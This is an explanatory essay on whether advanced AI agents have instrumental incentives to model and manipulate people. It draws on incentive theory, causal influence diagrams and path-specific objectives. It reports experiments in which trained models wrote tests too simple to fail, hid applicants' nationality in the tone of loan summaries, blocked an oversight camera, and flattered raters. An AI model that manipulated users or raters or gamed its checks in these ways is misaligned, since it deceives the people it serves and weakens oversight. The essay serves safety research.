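# Do advanced AI agents have instrumental reasons to model and influence people?

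## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well their expected results serve an objective. A simple example is a scheduling assistant that has to get a busy person to confirm a meeting. The assistant must guess when that person reads messages, because a request sent at the wrong hour may sit unread until the slot is gone. It could also ask the person to check messages at another time, such as before lunch.

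Several writers on AI safety have argued that advanced agents that act among people will have instrumental reasons to model and influence those people, under a wide range of objectives and whether or not anyone stands to profit. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps with a further objective. The technical literature mostly calls this an incentive, a term that doesn't imply feelings or desires.

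The claim is that advanced agents have a reason to model people and a reason to influence them, and an agent could have one without the other. A model of a person is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what that person believes, wants or will do. A table of past reply times would count. An agent has a reason to model people when the information would be valuable to it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines the value of information in the usual way, as the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with the information minus the expected value of the best it can make without it. In the idealised case this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information would not change any decision. People also model the agent, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent must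 allow for others' predictions of it in order to predict them accurately.

The other part of the claim is that agents have a reason to influence people. Influence here means any change an agent causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, feelings or behaviour, whether open or hidden, welcome or not. An agent has a reason to influence someone only if its actions can change that person and the change would help it achieve its goal. A heating controller that can predict when the residents come home will save fuel, but it can't bring them home earlier, so it has a reason to model them but not to influence them. The scheduling assistant's task does involve some influence, because it needs people to confirm. How far beyond a plain request it has reason to go is an open question.

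### How the idea developed

The claim comes from a more general argument about instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These included improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2013) brings people into the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, with the example of a chess robot whose only objective is to win games against good players. The robot has no customers or advertisers, but more computing power and money would help it win. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation and theft among the ways to get such resources from others, and trading and spying among the ways to get information.

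The best-known form of the argument is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He does not list influence over people. He comes closest when he remarks that agents will value many kinds of information, and that an agent might alter its own goals to make a good impression on potential partners. To conclude that an agent has a reason to influence people, we must also assume that people hold resources, information or permissions that the agent could use and could get more easily by influencing them than by other means.

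Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first published in 2014) took that step at length. Hibbard lists social behaviours that help people survive and reproduce, among them learning others' secrets, keeping one's own, controlling others without seeming to, and being liked or feared. He argues that a utility-maximising agent, which picks the actions with the highest expected score on a fixed measure, would have reason for most of them. Better observations, including of facts that someone considers secret, would improve the agent's predictions and so raise its score. The agent also acts on the world, so it would gain from controlling others, especially those whose objectives conflict with its own. Hibbard suggests that a system might even try to make its users fall in love with it, because the affection of millions would widen its influence.

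Hibbard also notes that an agent of this kind will spy, lie or manipulate only if doing so raises expected utility, and that a utility function can express a preference against all three. Hibbard therefore rejects the word "drives" in favor of "unintended instrumental actions". Bostrom similarly objected that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though filing one helps with many aims.

The most compact statement is a short encyclopedia entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If any goal of an artificial general intelligence involves steps that pass through its programmers or users, writes Yudkowsky in *User manipulation*, then by default the system has an instrumental incentive to "optimize" those people along with everything else. A companion entry, Yudkowsky (2016), *User maximization*, locates the trouble in the way a designer writes the objective. Suppose the system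 chooses a policy *p*, a rule for acting, so as to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. Written out over the possible instructions *i*, that probability is

P(success | *p*) = Σᵢ P(user gives *i* | *p*) × P(system carries out *i* | *i*, *p*)

The designer meant the system to raise the second factor by getting better at doing what the user asks. But the policy also appears in the first factor, so the system can raise the total by steering the user towards instructions that are easy to carry out. If the designer instead treats the instructions as a constant, fixed outside the formula, the first factor no longer depends on *p* and the system cannot raise the total this way. The argument does not involve money. It does assume that the system searches over its effects on the user, which is a strong assumption about any particular machine, and Yudkowsky's "by default"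 allows for designs that avoid the result.

### Three routes from a task to a person

Yudkowsky's example belongs to the most familiar route, in which an agent depends on people to reach its goal. They give the instructions, hold the passwords, approve the purchase or answer the message, and the agent does better if they act sooner or differently.

Less obviously, an agent can benefit from influencing people because doing so can make them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a content recommendation system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its score would rise if it made better predictions, but also if its users became more predictable, either because their interests narrowed or because the less predictable users left. In this case, the system doesn't need anyone's permission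 or help, and it gains even if users click less.

The remaining route exists because people often supply the signal used to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a system's outputs, fit a reward function to them, and train the system to score well on it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system can do better under such training by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard describes an approval-seeking agent that drugs its judges. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a milder possibility, that language models may sound authoritative even when wrong because raters approve of the tone.

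All three could apply to the scheduling assistant. It benefits if the recipient reads messages before lunch, it becomes more accurate if the recipient settles into a fixed routine, and if the recipient rates its work, it benefits if they are easily pleased. But each depends on a different feature of the set-up, so a designer can remove one without removing the others. For example, an assistant that nobody rates still needs the recipient to answer.

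### What "independently of commercial motives" leaves in

A commercial motive is a company's aim of profit or engagement. A company can build this aim into an agent's objective, as when it trains a video recommender to maximise watch time and so gives it a reason to keep people watching. Reasons independent of commercial motives exclude those that exist only because an objective encodes such an aim. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) helpfully lists agents that steer the people they deal with separately from advertisers, platform operators and developers who shape an agent's behaviour through contract terms, default settings or commercial incentives.

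The exclusion does not cover products just because companies sell them, since a scheduling assistant needs its answer whether or not the user pays for a subscription. Nor does it cover the purposes of the people who set the task. A public library with no revenue at stake could score a book recommender on the accuracy of its predictions, which would give the recommender a reason to make readers' choices more predictable. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar case from testing, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

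"Non-commercial" also differs from "unintended". Carroll and colleagues consider only manipulation that arises without explicit human intent, which can include commercial cases. A click-maximising recommender may manipulate people for commercial reasons even though no engineer meant it to. A government that deploys a persuasive chatbot intends the influence but may earn nothing from it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also identifies an ethical difficulty where neither profit nor anyone's intention explains an influence, because it is unclear how to evaluate people's being misled when there is no identifiable human intention behind it.

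### Influence and manipulation

Most influence is ordinary. The assistant does nothing wrong when it influences a recipient by writing "could you look at this before noon?" Manipulation is influence that works by covert or deceptive means, or by exploiting a weakness. The assistant would be manipulating the recipient if it falsely added that another client was about to take the slot.

That definition takes a side in an unsettled debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion.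 Many cases of manipulation involve secrecy, but nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard not to notice, and people still call them manipulative. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, which covers both hidden and open cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Coercion is usually considered separate because it changes a person's options by threats or force and leaves their reasoning intact.

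Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A definition of manipulation may include or leave out any of these.

In their informal definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. The strength of the incentive depends on what the system can do. Because a system's reward tends to depend on what people do, it will often have something to gain from changing them if it can do so easily, but little if its outputs barely affect them.

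Intent is present when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies no view about machine minds. It is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message that a system produces once while trying out actions at random. Intent is hard to measure. Under one possible test, an action is intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better from any of them according to its own model of the world and its own utility function. Neither is easy to inspect in a language model.

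Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Nagging doesn't fit neatly into either category, which is a reason to keep "exploiting a weakness" in the definition.

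Harm is the most contested of the four terms. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would have happened without the action, which is difficult because people's beliefs and tastes change anyway, often for the better. Treating all deliberate influence as harmful avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because it also counts beneficial influence as harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises for students, which has an incentive to change what the students believe and would be useless if it did not change it.

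In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. They hold that manipulation always does "process harm", even when it fails, because it subverts a person's capacity to reason. It does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. They measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor way to estimate damage.

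### Present, revealed, pursued

An AI system could benefit from influencing people without actually doing so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

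A recommender, for example, can gain by driving away users who are hard to predict. This incentive exists whenever some kinds of user are more predictable than others. It may stay hidden from a myopic learner, whose training counts only immediate results and so ignores how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. Engineers might then add an outer loop that compares several learners over longer periods and copies the most successful. That comparison includes the effects of changes in audience, so the incentive is revealed even though the performance measure is the same. The system still may not pursue it, because working out which recommendations repel which users may be too difficult, or another way of improving the score may work better.

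Because of these steps, a system's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has an incentive to influence people. A system that leaves people alone may have no such incentive, a hidden one, or a revealed one that it has not yet learned to exploit. In the last two cases, more training or a different algorithm could lead it to act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from human text full of flattery, pressure and deceit, so a model can also produce manipulative sentences by imitation, even when nothing in its situation rewards them. To show that an agent influences people for instrumental reasons, an experimenter has to vary the payoff and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

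## When does an agent have a reason to learn about a person, and when to change one?

Whether an agent can gain by learning about a person or by changing one depends a good deal on how its task is set up. A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows what the agent chooses, what it observes when it chooses, what its score depends on, and which of these affect which others. We can then apply simple rules to the graph to find which incentives the set-up allows, before the agent has done anything.

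### Reading a causal influence diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the diagrams' three kinds of node from first principles. A rectangle stands for a decision, a diamond or octagon for the utility the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing affects another. An arrow into a decision, usually dotted, means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, so an agent cannot observe the result of a choice it has yet to make.

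Their running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system can observe only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from physical activity to the step count and to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. The system would do better if it knew the user's true activity, and the step count helps because it reflects that activity. Suppose the tracker also reports a walking distance that it calculates from the steps alone. The distance correlates with fitness too, but it adds no information for a system that already has the step count.

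The rule behind this result is called d-separation. Information passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already observes something along the way. The rule reverses when two causes share an effect, and observing that effect lets information pass between them. For example, a burglary and a small earthquake are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. Someone who knows the alarm has sounded will think a burglary less likely after learning of an earthquake.

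### Four incentive concepts

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define four concepts, two about information and two about control. In one example, a system chooses which posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions.

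*Value of information* here is the notion Bostrom used, applied to a node in a graph. The recommender would gain from knowing the user's original opinions.

A *response incentive* exists if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in the variable. This requires some way for information about the change to reach the agent. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors have broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, but the pilot can't respond to it. The recommender can respond to original opinions because its model reflects them.

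A variable has *value of control* if being able to set it would raise the agent's best expected score. Carey and colleagues object that this definition includes outcomes the agent has no way to bring about. For instance, a chess program would always gain from its opponent resigning immediately, even if none of its moves could cause that.

The *instrumental control incentive* is narrower, because it counts only the control that an agent has through its own decision. It exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* for which

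E[U with X as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's total score. The left side uses the agent's actual decision for everything except the effect through X. For the recommender, this means keeping the posts the same but giving the user the opinions that different posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the user's opinions are a means of getting clicks.

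Each concept has a graphical test. A directed path is one that follows the arrows.

| Concept | The graph allows it for X when | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not an effect of the decision, and it carries information about the objective beyond what the agent already observes | Original opinions; the model of them |
| Response incentive | A directed path runs from X to the decision through an observation worth having | Original opinions; the model of them |
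| Value of control | A directed path runs from X to the objective, ignoring observations not worth having | Original opinions; the model; influenced opinions; clicks |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path runs from the decision through X to the objective | Influenced opinions; clicks |

This graph includes the user's opinions twice, before and after the posts. The recommender has reason to learn the original opinions, which it cannot change, and to change the later ones, which it cannot observe in advance. The graph does not include profit. A non-profit that scored the system on petition signatures would create the same path if the posts changed opinions and those opinions affected who signed.

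*Agent Incentives* proves that the tests are sound and complete, which means that no choice of numbers can produce the incentive without the path, and at least one choice will produce it when the path is there. Because the real numbers may not be among those that do, the method is most useful for ruling incentives out, as Carey (2024) also emphasises in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*.

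### The meeting example in numbers

The scheduling assistant example shows how an agent's reason to learn about a person interacts with its reason to influence them. Suppose half of people read their messages in the morning and half in the evening. The assistant sends each person one request to confirm a meeting. A well-timed request succeeds with probability 0.8 and a badly timed one with probability 0.4.

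An assistant that knows nothing about the recipient has to guess, and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it knows each recipient's habit, it always sends at the right time and succeeds with probability 0.8, so the value of information is 0.2.

Suppose the assistant can first ask people to read their messages in the morning, and 90% then do. It can send every request in the morning and succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, so influence alone achieves most of what knowing each person's habit would. But if the assistant can also check each person's habit before sending, asking people to change adds nothing, because a well-timed request works equally well at either hour.

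The result changes if evening readers confirm with probability only 0.6, perhaps because they are tired, even when the request is well timed. Knowledge alone then gives a confirmation probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Also moving people to the morning raises it to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

| | Neither | Knowledge only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening readers equally responsive | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
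| Evening readers less responsive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Let *q* be the share of people who read in the morning, *a* the chance of success with a well-timed morning request, *b* the chance with a well-timed evening request, and *c* the chance with a badly timed one. An assistant that sends everything in the morning succeeds with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*, so it gains from raising *q* whenever *a* is greater than *c*. An assistant that knows everyone's habits and times its requests to fit them succeeds with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, so it gains from raising *q* only if *a* is greater than *b*.

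An agent that cannot tell people apart therefore has a reason to make them alike. Good information removes that reason, and the agent then has a reason to influence a person only if some states of that person serve its objective better than others, even after it has adapted to each state as well as it can. Exact ties between states are probably rare in real people, so most tasks that depend on people will leave some reason to influence them, though it may be very small. These figures also leave out the burden of asking, which could easily cancel a gain of 0.08.

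### What the graph leaves out

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the graphical tests cannot compare the strength of incentives. Both versions of the example contain the path from the request through the person's habit to the confirmation, even though a well-informed assistant gains nothing by asking in one of them. The path would also exist if the request moved only one person in a hundred from evening to morning, which would raise the uninformed assistant's chance of success from 0.600 to 0.604.

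The method also requires knowing the causal structure. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so data on what people saw and what they clicked may not be enough. The causal structure is hard to establish when the variables are a person's beliefs. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions will wrongly conclude that the recommender has no reason to change those opinions.

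The graph also does not show whether a system will learn to exploit an incentive. The analysis predicts behaviour without looking inside the agent. It assumes that the agent is, in Carey and colleagues' phrase, "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, a path in the graph shows that an incentive may be present, but whether it is revealed or pursued depends on the training method and the agent's abilities.

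### Incentive and intention

An agent can have an incentive to influence someone and still influence them only by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that separates intended influence from accidental influence. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that other action were guaranteed to have the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

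In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps side effects out. The full definition also restricts intentions to particular circumstances, so a video recommender doesn't intend a user to keep watching when the user has fallen asleep with the app on.

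By this definition, the scheduling assistant intends to change people's habits when it asks them to read its messages in the morning, because the request would be pointless if they were going to switch anyway. Suppose instead that it sends all its messages in the morning and some people gradually start checking them then. Even if that new habit were guaranteed, sending messages in the evening would not be just as good, so the change is a side effect.

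Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives share the same graphical test, which requires a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. An instrumental control incentive is a fact about optimal policies, whereas an intention concerns the agent's actual policy. In one of their examples, a user watches any video that is addictive or matches their taste. A recommender that maximises watch time can get a perfect score either by matching tastes or by showing only addictive videos. It intends the user to watch in both cases, and its objective does not favour the helpful policy over the harmful one.

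Researchers can also test for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model was told to make a user say "banana" once, and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already mentioned a banana but kept going when the user mentioned an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model steered the user towards "monkey" first. The model was influencing a person instrumentally with no commercial aim, though the prompt supplied both the goal and the intermediate step.

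The same experiment can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Behaviour is good evidence of intention only if the experimenter changes the outcome without also changing what the agent knows or values, which is hard to do with a language model.

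### Removing the reason to influence

If an agent has an incentive to change people only when there is a causal path from its actions through them to its objective, a designer can try to cut that path. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a frozen, separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

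A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) illustrates the effect. A system suggests up to five posts in turn, and the user sees each new suggestion only after clicking on the previous one. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts would earn 2.0 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. A system that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions expects only about 0.66 clicks from the pandas, so it shows cats. This second system gains nothing by changing the user's taste, but it gets about half as many clicks as the first.

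The design also needs an accurate model of the opinions each person held before the system influenced them. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post, or assuming that seeing one post does not affect whether a user clicks on another. The same commenter replies that this assumption is false in practice, and that one post per user leaves so little data that recommendations may get much worse.

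Armstrong and Gorman use a commercial example to raise a deeper problem, which is statistical and would arise in any setting. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who wields an expensive mace. Losing makes the player overrate the mace, and watching the opponent teaches the player how to use one. The designers instruct the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. But the ranking and the skill always change together in the data, so the system can attribute the purchases to the skill, which the instruction doesn't cover, and keep promoting the mace.

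The researchers who proposed the design agreed that removing a control incentive does not protect a variable from influence. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than side effects, because the system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the person. This seems right in practice, because the guarantee holds for an agent that correctly calculates what would have happened to an uninfluenced person, and a trained system has only an estimate.

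Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises expected utility given all of its effects, including its effect on the delicate part Z. Under a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates *a* as if Z had developed the way it would have under some default action *a*₀:

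ordinary objective: E[U(*a*, Z under *a*)]

path-specific objective: E[U(*a*, Z under *a*₀)]

The agent's choice of *a* does not affect the second Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it. The frozen model of opinions is a special case in which Z stays as it was at the start. Designers can also predict how Z would develop under a trusted policy, or use a rule for how it tends to change on its own.

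In a simple test of path-specific objectives, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because it evaluates its options as if the person would stay where they are. If the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route, and its objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

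When the objective treats reading habits as the delicate part, the scheduling assistant gains nothing by asking people to change. An informed assistant facing the less responsive evening readers stays at 0.70 instead of reaching 0.78, and an uninformed one stays at 0.60 instead of reaching 0.76. The assistant then has more reason to learn about people, because knowing their habits is worth 0.10 with this objective and only 0.02 without it. A designer who protects people from influence in this way may therefore give the assistant more reason to intrude on their privacy. The opposite can happen in tasks where an agent uses knowledge about people mainly to influence them more effectively.

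An agent with no motive to change a person's preferences can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested three versions of an objective designed to remove that motive, running each 100 times in a simulated recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the system, such as users' preferences, is also "stable", meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. They add that this could fail if the posts a user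 finds most interesting happen to be the ones that radicalise them.

The approach is hard to apply. Designers must draw the causal graph, observe or estimate psychological states, and work out what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone cannot reveal what would have happened when effects unfold over several steps. Designers must also make an ethical choice about which parts of a person are delicate.

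### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a related way of removing incentives, a Google DeepMind training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the agent receives only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The paper uses the same graphical test to prove that the agent has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not over any later state or reward. It describes the predicted-clicks recommender as a special case.

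They compared ordinary training with MONA in three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught it to write tests too simple to fail. In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, so that identical finances sounded worse for an applicant of one nationality than for another. In the third, ordinary training taught an agent in a grid world to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented all three behaviours. But when the approval in the loan task came from simulating what would happen next, instead of from a judgement made in advance, the model again hid the nationality in its summaries.

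None of these tasks involves a person whose opinions the agent could change, and the theory is less reassuring about people than about cameras. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The method also does not address sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, because a single flattering answer can earn the reward. The agent therefore still has a reason to impress a person now, though no longer to cultivate them over many steps for a later payoff. The method may also reduce performance, since the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

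The approval itself may be hard to get right. In the original camera experiment, which used a perfect overseer, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, replaced the perfect overseer with ones that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so short training may explain much of the failure. The short training also gave the agents little chance to learn how to cheat.

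## Why does acting among people call for predicting them and oneself?

In a causal influence diagram, a person's habits are facts that the agent can learn or change, but people also form expectations about the agent and act on them. Suppose the scheduling assistant has never sent reminders, and 70% of people confirm at the first request. If a reminder would get half of the rest to confirm, then judging by the past record, reminders would raise the success rate to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. But once people learn that a reminder always follows, many stop answering the first request. If only 30% now confirm at once, the success rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is lower than the 0.70 the assistant achieved without reminders.

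In general, the results of an agent's action depend on how people respond, and their response depends partly on what they expect the agent to do next. To predict the response, the agent has to estimate those expectations. People base them on how the agent behaves, so the agent also has to predict its own behaviour. For example, the assistant cannot forecast how many people will answer its first request without forecasting whether it will send a second.

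The last step fails if people's expectations of the agent don't depend on how it actually behaves. Someone who receives a single message from an unfamiliar assistant may guess how it will behave based on other software. The assistant then has reason to predict that guess, but not to predict its own behaviour.

In the example, the assistant also has a reason to influence people, because it does best, at 0.85, when they believe no reminder is coming and it sends one anyway.

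### An agent inside the world it predicts

Meulemans and colleagues call most reinforcement learning retrospective, meaning that the agent does more of what worked in the past. This is sound when the environment follows fixed rules, but not when it contains other learners. The assistant's 70% figure, for example, described a world without reminders. A prospective agent instead chooses its actions using a forecast of how others will change.

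Earlier methods let an agent estimate how its actions would affect what others learn, but they often assumed that the others did not do the same. Without that assumption, my forecast of you depends on your forecast of me, which depends on my forecast of you, and so on.

Meulemans and colleagues respond by placing the agent inside the world it models. A conventional or "decoupled" agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and treats its own choices as coming from outside them. An "embedded" agent assigns probabilities to possible universes. Each universe λ is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will perceive and what the agent will do, and it covers everyone else's behaviour too. The agent's forecast ρ is a weighted average:

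ρ(next event | history) = Σ_λ w(λ | history) × λ(next event | history)

The next event can be a percept, such as a reply, or one of the agent's own actions. After each event, the weight *w* shifts towards the universes that predicted it well. A decoupled agent updates its beliefs about the environment only when it perceives something, while an embedded agent also updates them when it acts, so its own action can be evidence about what others will do.

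An agent chooses by comparing the reward it expects given each available action. A realistic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it needs to predict what it will do afterwards. Because it has a record of improving, it comes to predict further improvement. Self-prediction is partly a substitute for unlimited planning, and an ideal agent that can plan its best action for every possible future does not use it when planning.

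The forecasts converge on the truth, even when other agents are still learning, if the agent gives the true universe some probability at the start. This condition is called the grain of truth. The forecasts converge because the agent's total expected prediction error is at most −log *w*\*, where *w*\* is that starting probability, however long the interaction lasts. For a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

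The grain of truth condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another. If Alice adds Bob's actual strategy to her list of hypotheses, her best response may change, and Bob's list may no longer contain her strategy. If Bob then adds it, his own strategy may change. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a predictor that every agent consults, and whose answers take into account that the agents consult it. They prove that such a predictor exists. But no computer could run their ideal agents, and they expect that practical approximations such as neural networks will probably violate the grain of truth. It is an open question how much of the benefit would remain.

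The main convergence result concerns games that repeat forever, where everyone sees every move. Agents that satisfy the condition eventually forecast the course of play as accurately as one likes and respond optimally to their forecasts. However, the result only guarantees accurate forecasts of what actually happens. An agent may wrongly expect an action to end in disaster, so it never tries the action and never learns that it was wrong. An agent could therefore predict people very well in their usual dealings with it and still be wrong about how they would respond to pressure it has never applied.

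### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues use a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so a decoupled agent defects. In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, so their choices must match. Each player then gets 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, so an embedded agent cooperates.

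The agent can have reason to cooperate even if it isn't certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it assigns a probability of *p* to facing a copy, and otherwise treats the other player's choice as unrelated to its own. By cooperating, it gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if not. The expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the agent cooperates if *p* is above one half.

Agents can also discover the similarity by playing. In one of the paper's examples, two copies that do not know they are copies play many rounds, and each cares only about the current round. Let α be the probability they first give to being copies, and let *m*ₖ be the probability that a strategy drawn at random from their list of hypotheses would defect in each of the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that they are copies is

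*p* = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*ₖ)

Copies are more likely than strangers to make a long run of matching moves, so such a run raises *p*. If α is 0.2, both agents start cooperating once *m*ₖ falls below 0.25, and they never stop. But if strategies that always defect against a defector make up 30% of the list, *m*ₖ never falls below 0.30 and the agents defect forever. The convergence theorem allows either outcome. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α because they give simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents.

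This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that, once taken, would give one reason to expect the best outcome. Philosophers dispute this theory. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and recommends defecting because neither player's choice affects the other's.

For the same reason, the cooperating agent does not influence its twin. The theorems show that idealised agents predict each other and, with a suitable starting belief, cooperate, but not that an agent that predicts itself will manipulate anyone. Reasoning from similarity should also work less well with people than with other machines. Two assistants that run on the same language model may behave almost identically, but an assistant's behaviour is weaker evidence of what a person will do.

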